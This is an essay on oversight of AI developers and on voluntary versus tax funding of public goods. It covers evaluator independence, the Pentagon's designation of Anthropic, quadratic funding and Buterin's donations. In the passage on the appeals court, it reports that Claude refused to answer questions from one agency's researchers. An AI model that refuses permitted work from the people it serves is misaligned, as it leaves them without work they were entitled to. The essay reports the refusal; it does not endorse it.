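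AI companies choose who evaluates them, and sometimes pay them. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accountants faced a similar conflict of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditors.

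Illinois's SB 315 makes audits of AI developers a legal requirement rather than a voluntary step. A state can require audits without employing the auditors, so this approach uses private expertise to meet a public requirement. It will work better if companies can't pick a lenient auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

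AI may have too few good evaluators for a lottery of this kind. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust" and raises the idea of jury duty for AI researchers. A public agency could run the lottery, hold the money and require companies to admit the evaluators it selected. It would need far fewer AI experts than an agency that did all the testing itself, but someone would still have to decide who was qualified.

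### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US defense department signed a contract with Anthropic in June 2024 to use its Claude models for classified work. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump White House, told Persuasion that the contract restricted the models' use for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that could find and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 with nearly the same limits. That fall, a new official at the department decided the limits were too strict and tried to renegotiate them.

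Ball thinks the surveillance limit mattered because of a gap in American law. The government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone, but it can often buy personal data from companies, and analyzing that data doesn't legally count as surveillance. Until recently, the cost of analysts protected most people. Suppose an analyst costs $150,000 a year and can follow ten people. Watching a million people would then cost $15 billion a year. If an AI agent could follow one person for $1 a day, watching the same million would cost $365 million a year. Buterin fears that AI will in this way remove the protection people get from a government's limited attention.

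AI laws generally exempt the military, so Anthropic's contract partly took the place of a law, with a private company trying to oversee the state. The department has its own policy requiring human judgment over the use of force, but it can rewrite that policy.

On 3 March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation barred the company's products from the department's own computers and from its contracts, including work by its contractors. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California ruled in August against the designation under one of the laws and called it "unlawful retaliation."

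On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would fail during combat. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

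The department has a reasonable case for not using Claude. Soldiers need to know what their equipment will do, and most people would rather have elected officials than a company's managers decide how an army fights. But the department could have canceled the contract and bought another model. By blacklisting Anthropic instead, it warned other companies what might happen if they insisted on limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could allow similar action against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

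Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government decisions in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

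This dispute complicates the usual dilemma, in which a weak state can't check AI developers and a strong one can commandeer them. In 2026 the United States had both problems, with a tiny testing center that had no permanent leader and a government that could still cut a leading developer off from military work. Mann's distinction between two kinds of state power helps explain this. A state can blacklist a company with little more than legal authority and a signature, but to understand the company's models it needs money, years of work and people who could earn more elsewhere. Keeping the testing center small therefore did not protect Anthropic from the Pentagon. Defensive accelerationists can support more public testing and still oppose a broad power to blacklist.

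### Who gets to use the best models

Buterin's objection to restricting users also applies between countries. In a November 2026 essay, he argued that people who compare AI to the industrial revolution will naturally not want it "dominated by a small group of people in one country." In Argentina, iProUP reports, access to the leading models already often depends on overcoming payment problems, identity checks and regional restrictions. If the best defensive tools stay in the United States, a hospital in Buenos Aires may face attackers who have stolen or copied those tools while it has no lawful way to get them.

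Public oversight can make this inequality worse. An American agency that approves releases will mainly consider American security, and companies may find it simpler to exclude foreigners than to argue with the agency. Large companies may also influence the rules. Il Foglio reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used the term "regulatory capture" about a planned White House framework for testing models before release. He doubted that the leading laboratories wanted an open model to succeed. Meta has a commercial interest in saying so, and it had just released a closed model, citing security.

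The case against open access is strongest for the most dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let everyone publish any model they like and prevent catastrophes, because nobody can take back a published model. If he is right, d/acc needs either some exception to openness or defenses that can withstand the most dangerous models. Foreign governments would have more reason to accept such an exception if it restricted dangerous uses rather than particular nationalities, and if their own testers could also examine the model.

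### Limiting the overseer

One remedy is to make the testing institute independent of the politicians who might want to use it. The American center is moving in the opposite direction. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to transfer three of its senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Supporters think the move could bring the center more attention and money. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

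A law could give the center's director a fixed term and require the center to publish its results. But legal independence doesn't guarantee much. President Trump removed the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board in May 2025, even though the board is supposed to be independent. A duty to publish may protect the center better than a fixed term, because outsiders would notice if the reports stopped. In August, members of Congress asked the center why its reports had stopped.

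It would be harder for anyone to control several overseers than one. Suppose that three overseers each have a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in a model. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 94%. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a safe model, and any one of them can block a release, they will block about 14% of safe models. It therefore makes sense to let any overseer raise an alarm but require wider agreement to stop a release. The overseers also need separate sources of information, because if they see only what the company chooses to show them, they will probably miss the same things.

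Congress is considering how much to centralize AI oversight. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would create an emergency power to shut down AI. As introduced, it put enforcement under one official at the Commerce Department and overrode state laws. Mowshowitz pointed out that if this official didn't want to enforce the law, nobody else could. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws that are less strict. States could then act when the federal government didn't, but developers would have to follow several sets of rules.

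Defensive accelerationists want people to be able to verify compliance for themselves. In July, Buterin urged Elon Musk and Zuckerberg to use their social networks to promote international AI agreements that the public could check, according to Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*. AI development would continue until a pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, signs that people were losing control of AI, or a similar event triggered a temporary slowdown. Agreeing on the triggers in advance would leave leaders less room to act on a whim. But someone would have to measure the triggers, and most countries rely on a public statistics agency for their unemployment rate. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the American agency after a weak jobs report.

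Cryptography can replace some of this trust. An evaluator could publish a short digital fingerprint of the model it had tested, and secure hardware in the company's data center could confirm that the model serving the public had the same fingerprint, without revealing the model. This would show that the company hadn't substituted a different model, but not that the evaluator's tests were good. Verifying that a whole country has stopped developing AI is much harder. Jeremie Harris, Edouard's brother and cofounder, told Shapira that the technology to confirm this confidently for China does not yet exist. International agreements will probably need inspectors as well as cryptography for some time.

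Courts can check both developers and governments. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a judge can order a company to hand over internal documents that it would never show a voluntary evaluator. Minnesota's suit against the tobacco industry in the 1990s forced the release of more than 30 million pages of documents. But the state's attorney general and an insurer brought that case after cigarettes had been killing people for decades. Lawsuits can't replace someone who examines a model before it causes harm.

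Anthropic's lawsuits show that courts can also protect a company from the state, although slowly. The California ruling came more than five months after the designation, and the Washington court was reluctant to second-guess the government on national security. A small company might have gone bankrupt or given in while it waited.

Courts could limit an emergency power to halt AI. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to stop the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Congress could make an order to stop deployment expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it, as with temporary restraining orders in federal court. The government could then act within hours, but it couldn't hold up a company indefinitely to win concessions. The judge would need evidence from an expert who had no stake in the company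 and didn't answer to the officials who issued the order. A well-funded institute that published its work could provide that evidence.

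## Whether voluntary funding can replace taxes

Testing AI models, filtering the air in schools and securing small water plants all cost money every year, and they protect people whether or not they pay. Governments handle this by taxing everybody. Buterin has spent years designing voluntary alternatives, which are the closest d/acc comes to a substitute for public provision.

### Why people give too little

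Suppose a town of 100 households wants to test its sewage for viruses. The first $1,000 of testing each year is worth $30 to each household, or $3,000 in total. A second $1,000 is worth $15 to each, or $1,500 in total, and a third is worth $8 to each, or $800 in total. The town should spend $2,000, because the third $1,000 of testing costs more than it is worth. But if the town asks each household for a voluntary $20, any household can free-ride, which means keeping its $20 and still getting nearly all the benefit as long as the others pay.

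In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson showed that a group should keep spending on a public good until the next dollar is worth exactly one dollar to all its members combined. Donors stop much sooner, because each of them stops when the next dollar is worth a dollar to her alone. At that point, in a town of 100 similar households, the next dollar would be worth $100 to the town. The shortfall grows with the number of people who benefit, so it is especially large for pandemic defenses, which benefit almost everyone.

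Majority voting can also get the amount wrong. If 40 households would each gain $100 from a $1,000 program and the other 60 would gain nothing, the majority will reject it although it is worth $4,000. Buterin and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl introduced quadratic funding in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). They call the democratic state perhaps the most important institution for supplying public goods, but think it serves small communities and unfamiliar ideas badly because it relies on majority voting.

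### How quadratic funding works

In quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, so the project receives $10,000. The donors supply $100 of that, and a matching fund supplies the other $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project receives $100, with no match.

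The rule is meant to cancel out free-riding. When 100 people have each given $1, one more cent from any of them raises the project's funding by about a dollar. A donor who receives only a hundredth of the benefit therefore has as much reason to give as if her gift were unmatched and all the benefit were hers. Buterin and his coauthors prove that if donors act separately, know what the project is worth to them, and ignore the cost of the match, each project receives exactly the amount Samuelson recommended.

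Real donors may not respond so precisely. In an experiment published in 2007, the economists Dean Karlan and John List wrote to more than 50,000 past donors to an American nonprofit. An offer to match donations raised the money received per letter by 19%, but donors gave no more when the match was three-to-one than when it was one-to-one. If people respond this weakly to larger matches, quadratic funding will still show which projects are popular, but it won't reliably produce the right amount of funding.

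### Who fills the matching fund

Buterin and colleagues' basic model funds the match with a tax on every citizen, but they expect most real matching funds to come from philanthropists or a government budget. Quadratic funding is therefore a way to divide money that somebody else has already raised. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) calls whoever provides this money the sponsor, and examines how much efficiency falls when the sponsor's money is limited.

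The match grows so quickly that no sponsor could pay it in full for a large project. If a million people gave $1 each, the rule would award the project $1 trillion. Buterin and his coauthors acknowledge that for widely supported goods, donations would supply only a small fraction of the money and would mainly show what people want.

Their solution is to pay a fixed share of the match. Suppose that ten projects each have 100 donors who give $1. The full match would cost $99,000, but the sponsor has only $9,900, so it pays a tenth and each project receives $1,090. Funding then stops when the next dollar would produce roughly $10 of benefits. That is too early by Samuelson's standard, but for a project that benefits 10,000 people equally, it is a thousand times closer to that standard than unmatched donations would get. The comparison is less encouraging for national defense against pandemics,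 where a sponsor with millions of dollars might be able to pay only a tiny share of the match.

### Fake identities and collusion

A rule that rewards a large number of donors also rewards anyone who can pretend to be many people. Suppose the fund pays a tenth of the full match, and one man poses as 20 people who each give $1 to a project he owns. The full match would be $380, so he gets back his $20 plus $38, or $58 in total. Buterin and his coauthors get $40 because they leave out part of their own formula. They also conclude that a fraudster needs more than ten identities to profit, but two are enough under the complete formula.

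They expect real people who conspire to be less of a problem, because each conspirator has a reason to cheat the others. If 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, it receives about $1 million, or $10,000 for each of them. A member who secretly gave nothing would save $1,000 and lose only about $200 of her share. The plot should therefore collapse unless the members can check on one another. On a public blockchain they often can, because anyone can look up which account paid which project. Engineers have built systems that hide individual donations from would-be bribers, but they make the process harder to run and understand.

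Buterin and his coauthors admit that if nobody can control fraud, quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground." They consider identity checks the most clearly necessary remedy, followed by audits and large fines. A government already has a register of citizens and the power to fine people, but a voluntary scheme has to find substitutes, such as asking donors to link several online accounts that would be tedious to fake. Even the anonymous proofs of citizenship that Buterin favors depend on state-issued passports.

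### Paying afterwards, and tracing the credit

Even honest donors may give to the wrong projects. Vitalik Buterin acknowledges that quadratic funding quickly becomes a popularity contest in which project leaders spend a lot of effort campaigning. Donors give to an app they open every day but not to a small piece of code it depends on. Log4j, the logging tool whose flaw caused serious trouble in 2021, was such a project, because few people whose software relied on it had heard of it.

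Retroactive funding tries to avoid this by paying for results. It rests on the idea that people can agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. Optimism, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, has a group of "badge holders" decide which finished projects to reward. Buterin thinks that campaigning matters less with a small group of judges, but friendships with the judges matter more.

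Somebody also has to pay for the work before the reward arrives. A volunteer with rent to pay needs money in advance, as Moderna did, while Pfizer could wait. Investors could lend her the money in return for part of the reward, but only if they trusted that the judges would still be operating several years later and have enough money to pay it.

Deep funding is Buterin's attempt to fix these faults. He points to a study in which people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. He concludes that people are bad at judging the total value of something, so deep funding asks jurors for narrower comparisons, such as which of two programs contributed more to a third, and by how much. Together, the answers map how much each project contributed to the others.

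Suppose a digital wallet earns $1,000, and jurors decide that half of its value came from its own developers, 30% from a cryptography library and 20% from a networking tool. The library's share is $300. If a third of the library's value came from an older program, $100 of that goes to the program's author. Real software has too many dependencies for jurors to assess them all, so anyone may submit an AI model that estimates each one's share. The jurors judge a random sample, and the models whose estimates best match their judgments determine the payments.

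Deep funding is a promising way to find neglected software. It is harder to apply to clean air, because there is no record of which filter, window or sick-leave policy prevented an infection. Like quadratic funding, it also divides a fixed sum, so it still needs a source of money.

### The record of Gitcoin and Optimism

Gitcoin, the platform Buterin advised, began using quadratic funding in early 2019 with a matching fund of $25,000. The undated biography *Vitalik Buterin* puts the funding for open-source software at $20 million, mainly through Gitcoin. Gitcoin itself later counted more than $60 million. Most of the money has gone to people who build software for Ethereum, although Gitcoin opened a category for public health in spring 2020 and has since funded some work on climate and other causes.

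The Ethereum Foundation and cryptocurrency companies supplied much of the matching money, and they had a direct interest in better Ethereum software, so Gitcoin resembles a trade association that pays for research its members will use. Getting them to contribute is an achievement, because each could have waited for someone else to pay. But it is weak evidence that strangers would fund a flu vaccine or a water plant's security in the same way.

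Optimism has paid out larger sums. It gave $1 million to 58 projects in 2021. In January 2024 it awarded 30 million of its own tokens, then worth around $100 million, to 501 projects. Developers who kept their tokens had lost about nine-tenths of that value by the end of 2025. Fewer than 150 badge holders had to judge more than 600 applications in the 2024 round, too many for anyone to study closely. Optimism then held narrower rounds and experimented with letting badge holders vote on measures of usefulness instead of on each project.

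Optimism's arrangement looks somewhat like a tax, since the network set aside a fifth of its original tokens for these rewards and planned to add income from user fees. But a user who dislikes the fees can switch to another network within minutes, which discourages the managers from abusing their position and limits how much they can collect. A resident of Ohio can't so easily leave the United States to avoid paying for its vaccine stockpile. If she did leave, she would still benefit from the stockpile, because fewer infected Americans would travel.

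Reviews of these programs have found weaknesses and led to improvements. Since 2023, for example, Gitcoin has used a version of its matching rule that gives a smaller match to groups of donors who tend to support the same projects. But most of the reviews examine how the programs divided the money and whether people cheated. They seldom compare the winners with similar projects that got nothing, so it's hard to know how much useful work the money caused. Gitcoin has also struggled to pay for itself, and in 2025 it closed the unit that built its grant software because it wasn't bringing in enough revenue.

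### Large gifts from one donor

The largest sums for d/acc's causes have come from Buterin, mostly by accident. In 2020 the anonymous creator of Shiba Inu, a dog-themed joke cryptocurrency, sent him half of all the coins without being asked. According to Fortune (2021), the creator presented this as a sign of trust, since Buterin could ruin the currency by selling. The price later rose sharply, and in May 2021 Buterin gave 50 trillion of the coins to CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid-19 relief in India. CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide* (2022) valued the gift at about $1.2 billion.

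Nobody could have sold that many coins for $1.2 billion. Fortune reported that the price fell by a third after the donation, before the charity could sell most of them. Buterin gave a similar number to the Future of Life Institute, which raised about $500 million from them, far more than he had expected. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, he had liked the institute's plans on biological, nuclear and AI risks. He objected when it later turned to political campaigns, so even a donor who gives hundreds of millions of dollars may not control how a charity spends the money.

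CryptoRelief was slow to spend its money. In 2023 DL News found that only $58 million had reached charities, 60 in all, although India's deadliest wave had ended by the summer of 2021. About $40 million was in a bank account in Puerto Rico. Indian law may have caused part of the delay, because it requires foreign donations to go through an organization with a special license. But DL News also reported that the fund had failed to publish the audited accounts it had promised. A public agency would have had to publish accounts, though it could have been just as slow.

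In January 2022 CryptoRelief agreed to send $100 million back to Buterin, who wanted to support riskier projects in other countries and used the money to start Balvi. NDTV reported that he planned to spend it personally, on vaccine research, air filtration and testing. He could therefore fund unusual ideas without persuading a committee, but the arrangement was hardly decentralized. Buterin limits his control over the results by requiring projects to be open source.

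His latest commitment is smaller. On 30 January 2026 he announced that he had withdrawn 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, to support open-source security, privacy and biotechnology over several years. The Ethereum Foundation was cutting spending at the time, and Buterin was taking over work that it would otherwise have funded. CVJ.CH's *Vitalik Buterin verkauft über 17'000 ETH für rund 35 Millionen Dollar* reports that the price of ether fell from about $3,000 to $1,875 in the first three weeks of February, which would have reduced the value of 16,384 ether from about $49 million to $31 million. Later reports, including iProUP's, put his spending on secure hardware, biodefense and cybersecurity at $40 million, which may be largely the same money.

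Cryptocurrency is also a risky way to hold money for cyber defense. If attackers found a way to break the cryptography that protects it, its price would collapse just when defenders most needed help. Buterin could reduce this risk by converting the fund's holdings into dollars early, as he did with much of the ether in February.

### One-off gifts and yearly budgets

The US government pays for medical defenses against pandemics and biological attacks mainly through BARDA, the national stockpile, and Project BioShield, which buys treatments that have no ordinary market. In fiscal year 2024, Congress gave these three about $2.8 billion and gave CISA, the cybersecurity agency, about $2.9 billion.

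| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, from the 2021 coins | About $500 million | One-off |
| Balvi | $100 million | One-off |
| CryptoRelief money that reached charities | $58 million | In total, by 2023 |
| Buterin's 2026 commitment | About $40 million | Over several years |
| Gitcoin | More than $60 million | In total, since 2019 |
| BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile | About $2.8 billion | Every year |
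| CISA | About $2.9 billion | Every year |

At these rates, Balvi's $100 million would fund the three biodefense programs for 13 days, and Buterin's 2026 commitment would fund CISA for five days. An endowment paying out 4% a year would need $70 billion to fund the biodefense programs alone, which is close to the entire endowment of the Gates Foundation, one of the world's richest charities. Emergencies cost far more, as Operation Warp Speed showed. Even the $5 billion of government money that Buterin once suggested for pandemic defenses is 50 times what Balvi received.

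A dollar of private money may still achieve more than a dollar of public money. Much of the stockpile's budget goes to replacing expired drugs kept for attacks that may never happen, while a small grant for a better air filter could eventually help every school. But somebody still has to replace the expired drugs, and donors seldom want to pay for the same thing every year.

For AI, by contrast, private donors could afford more testing than governments now provide. The Future of Life Institute's $500 million would pay for the American government's testing center for 50 years at its current budget of $10 million, or for Britain's larger institute for several years. But donors can't give a tester the legal right to examine a model, and the Future of Life Institute has spent part of its money on persuading governments to act.

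### What donors do well, and where they stop

The best historical case for voluntary funding is the polio vaccine. Americans mailed dimes and dollars to the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, better known as the March of Dimes, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938. With very little government money, the foundation paid for Jonas Salk's research and a 1954 trial of about 1.8 million children, and promised $9 million for doses before anyone knew the trial's result.

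The weaknesses appeared after the trial succeeded. In April 1955 the government licensed the vaccine within hours of hearing the results, with too few experts to check the manufacturers. One of them, Cutter Laboratories, released doses containing live virus, which paralyzed around 200 people and killed ten. The government then hired more scientists and tightened its inspections, and Congress voted $30 million that summer to help states vaccinate children. Donors also had an unusually strong reason to give, because polio returned every summer and most parents had seen a child in leg braces. People will not give as generously to prepare for a virus that doesn't exist yet.

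Donors can act quickly. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and several partners started Fast Grants, which aimed to decide on scientists' applications within 48 hours. It gave out more than $50 million for work on Covid-19. One grant helped researchers at Yale develop SalivaDirect, a cheap test that any qualified laboratory could perform without buying a particular company's kit. SalivaDirect is the kind of open defense Buterin wants, and the usual public funders would probably have taken months to approve the grant.

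But a government can act quickly when it has prepared. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which began with about £2 million of public money, enrolled its first patient in March 2020, within days of its scientists finishing the plan. By June it had shown that a cheap steroid saved lives among severely ill Covid-19 patients. The trial could move fast because the National Health Service already had research nurses in its hospitals, a form of state capacity that no grant could have created in a week.

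Private funders can also show governments what to do. In 1909 John D. Rockefeller gave $1 million for a five-year campaign against hookworm, a parasite that left many people in the American South weak and anemic. His staff worked through state health boards, tested and treated hundreds of thousands of people, and asked local governments to share the cost. The campaign helped persuade Southern states and counties to set up permanent health departments. Buterin's grants for air filters would achieve the most if school districts went on to buy filters themselves, because Balvi could pay for a convincing trial but not for filters in every classroom.

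Neither tax funding nor voluntary funding is as dependable as its supporters hope. Federal grants that help American health departments prepare for emergencies fell from $940 million in 2002 to $735 million in 2024, a cut of more than half after inflation, and the mRNA projects that Kennedy canceled in 2025 ended even faster. But a private donor can disappear altogether, as the FTX Future Fund did. The fund, which drew on a cryptocurrency fortune, promised well over $100 million in 2022 for work on AI safety, pandemics and other causes. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's whole staff resigned, and many recipients never got the money. When an elected government cuts a program, voters can demand it back, and the government still has the power to tax to pay for it.

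### Spending taxes without a central planner

A government can raise money through taxes and let citizens decide where some of it goes. Buterin and his coauthors point out that in 2018 New York City was adding $6 to every dollar that residents gave to candidates for city office, up to $175 per donor. They also count tax deductions as a kind of match. An American who pays a 37% tax rate and deducts a $1,000 gift gives up $630, and the government gives up the other $370. Much voluntary funding therefore already includes public money.

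Since the late 1990s, Hungary has let taxpayers direct 1% of their income tax to a nonprofit of their choice. They can't free-ride, because they owe the money either way. But animal shelters and charities for sick children have been among the most popular choices, which suggests that Buterin's popularity contest would continue with tax money and that few people would pick a sewage laboratory.

Quadratic funding could also make inequality worse. Suppose two schools, each with 200 families, compete for a city's clean-air fund. In the richer school 150 families give $25 each, and in the poorer one 60 families give $4 each. The richer school raises about 16 times as much, but the quadratic rule would award it 39 times as much because it has more donors as well as larger donations. Buterin and his coauthors assume that society has already distributed resources fairly by other means, which no city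 can assume. A city could instead give every family an equal voucher, paid for by taxes, though busy parents might still forget to use it.

Governments can also support neglected projects directly. After the Log4j flaw, Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now an agency, to pay for open-source software that many people depend on. By 2025 it had spent more than €20 million on about 60 projects, including Log4j and curl. Its yearly spending has been similar to Gitcoin's, and it comes from one country's budget. Officials choose the projects, but the results are free for everyone and the agency gains no power over users. The agency could use deep funding to find programs its staff have overlooked, which would give juries a steady budget to divide.

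These mechanisms suit decisions where local people know more than officials and where leaving one project unfunded does little harm to the others. They work poorly for defenses that are only as strong as their weakest point, because attackers may choose the water plant that drew the least support. A government could pay for a minimum standard everywhere and let citizens divide an additional fund for improvements and new ideas.
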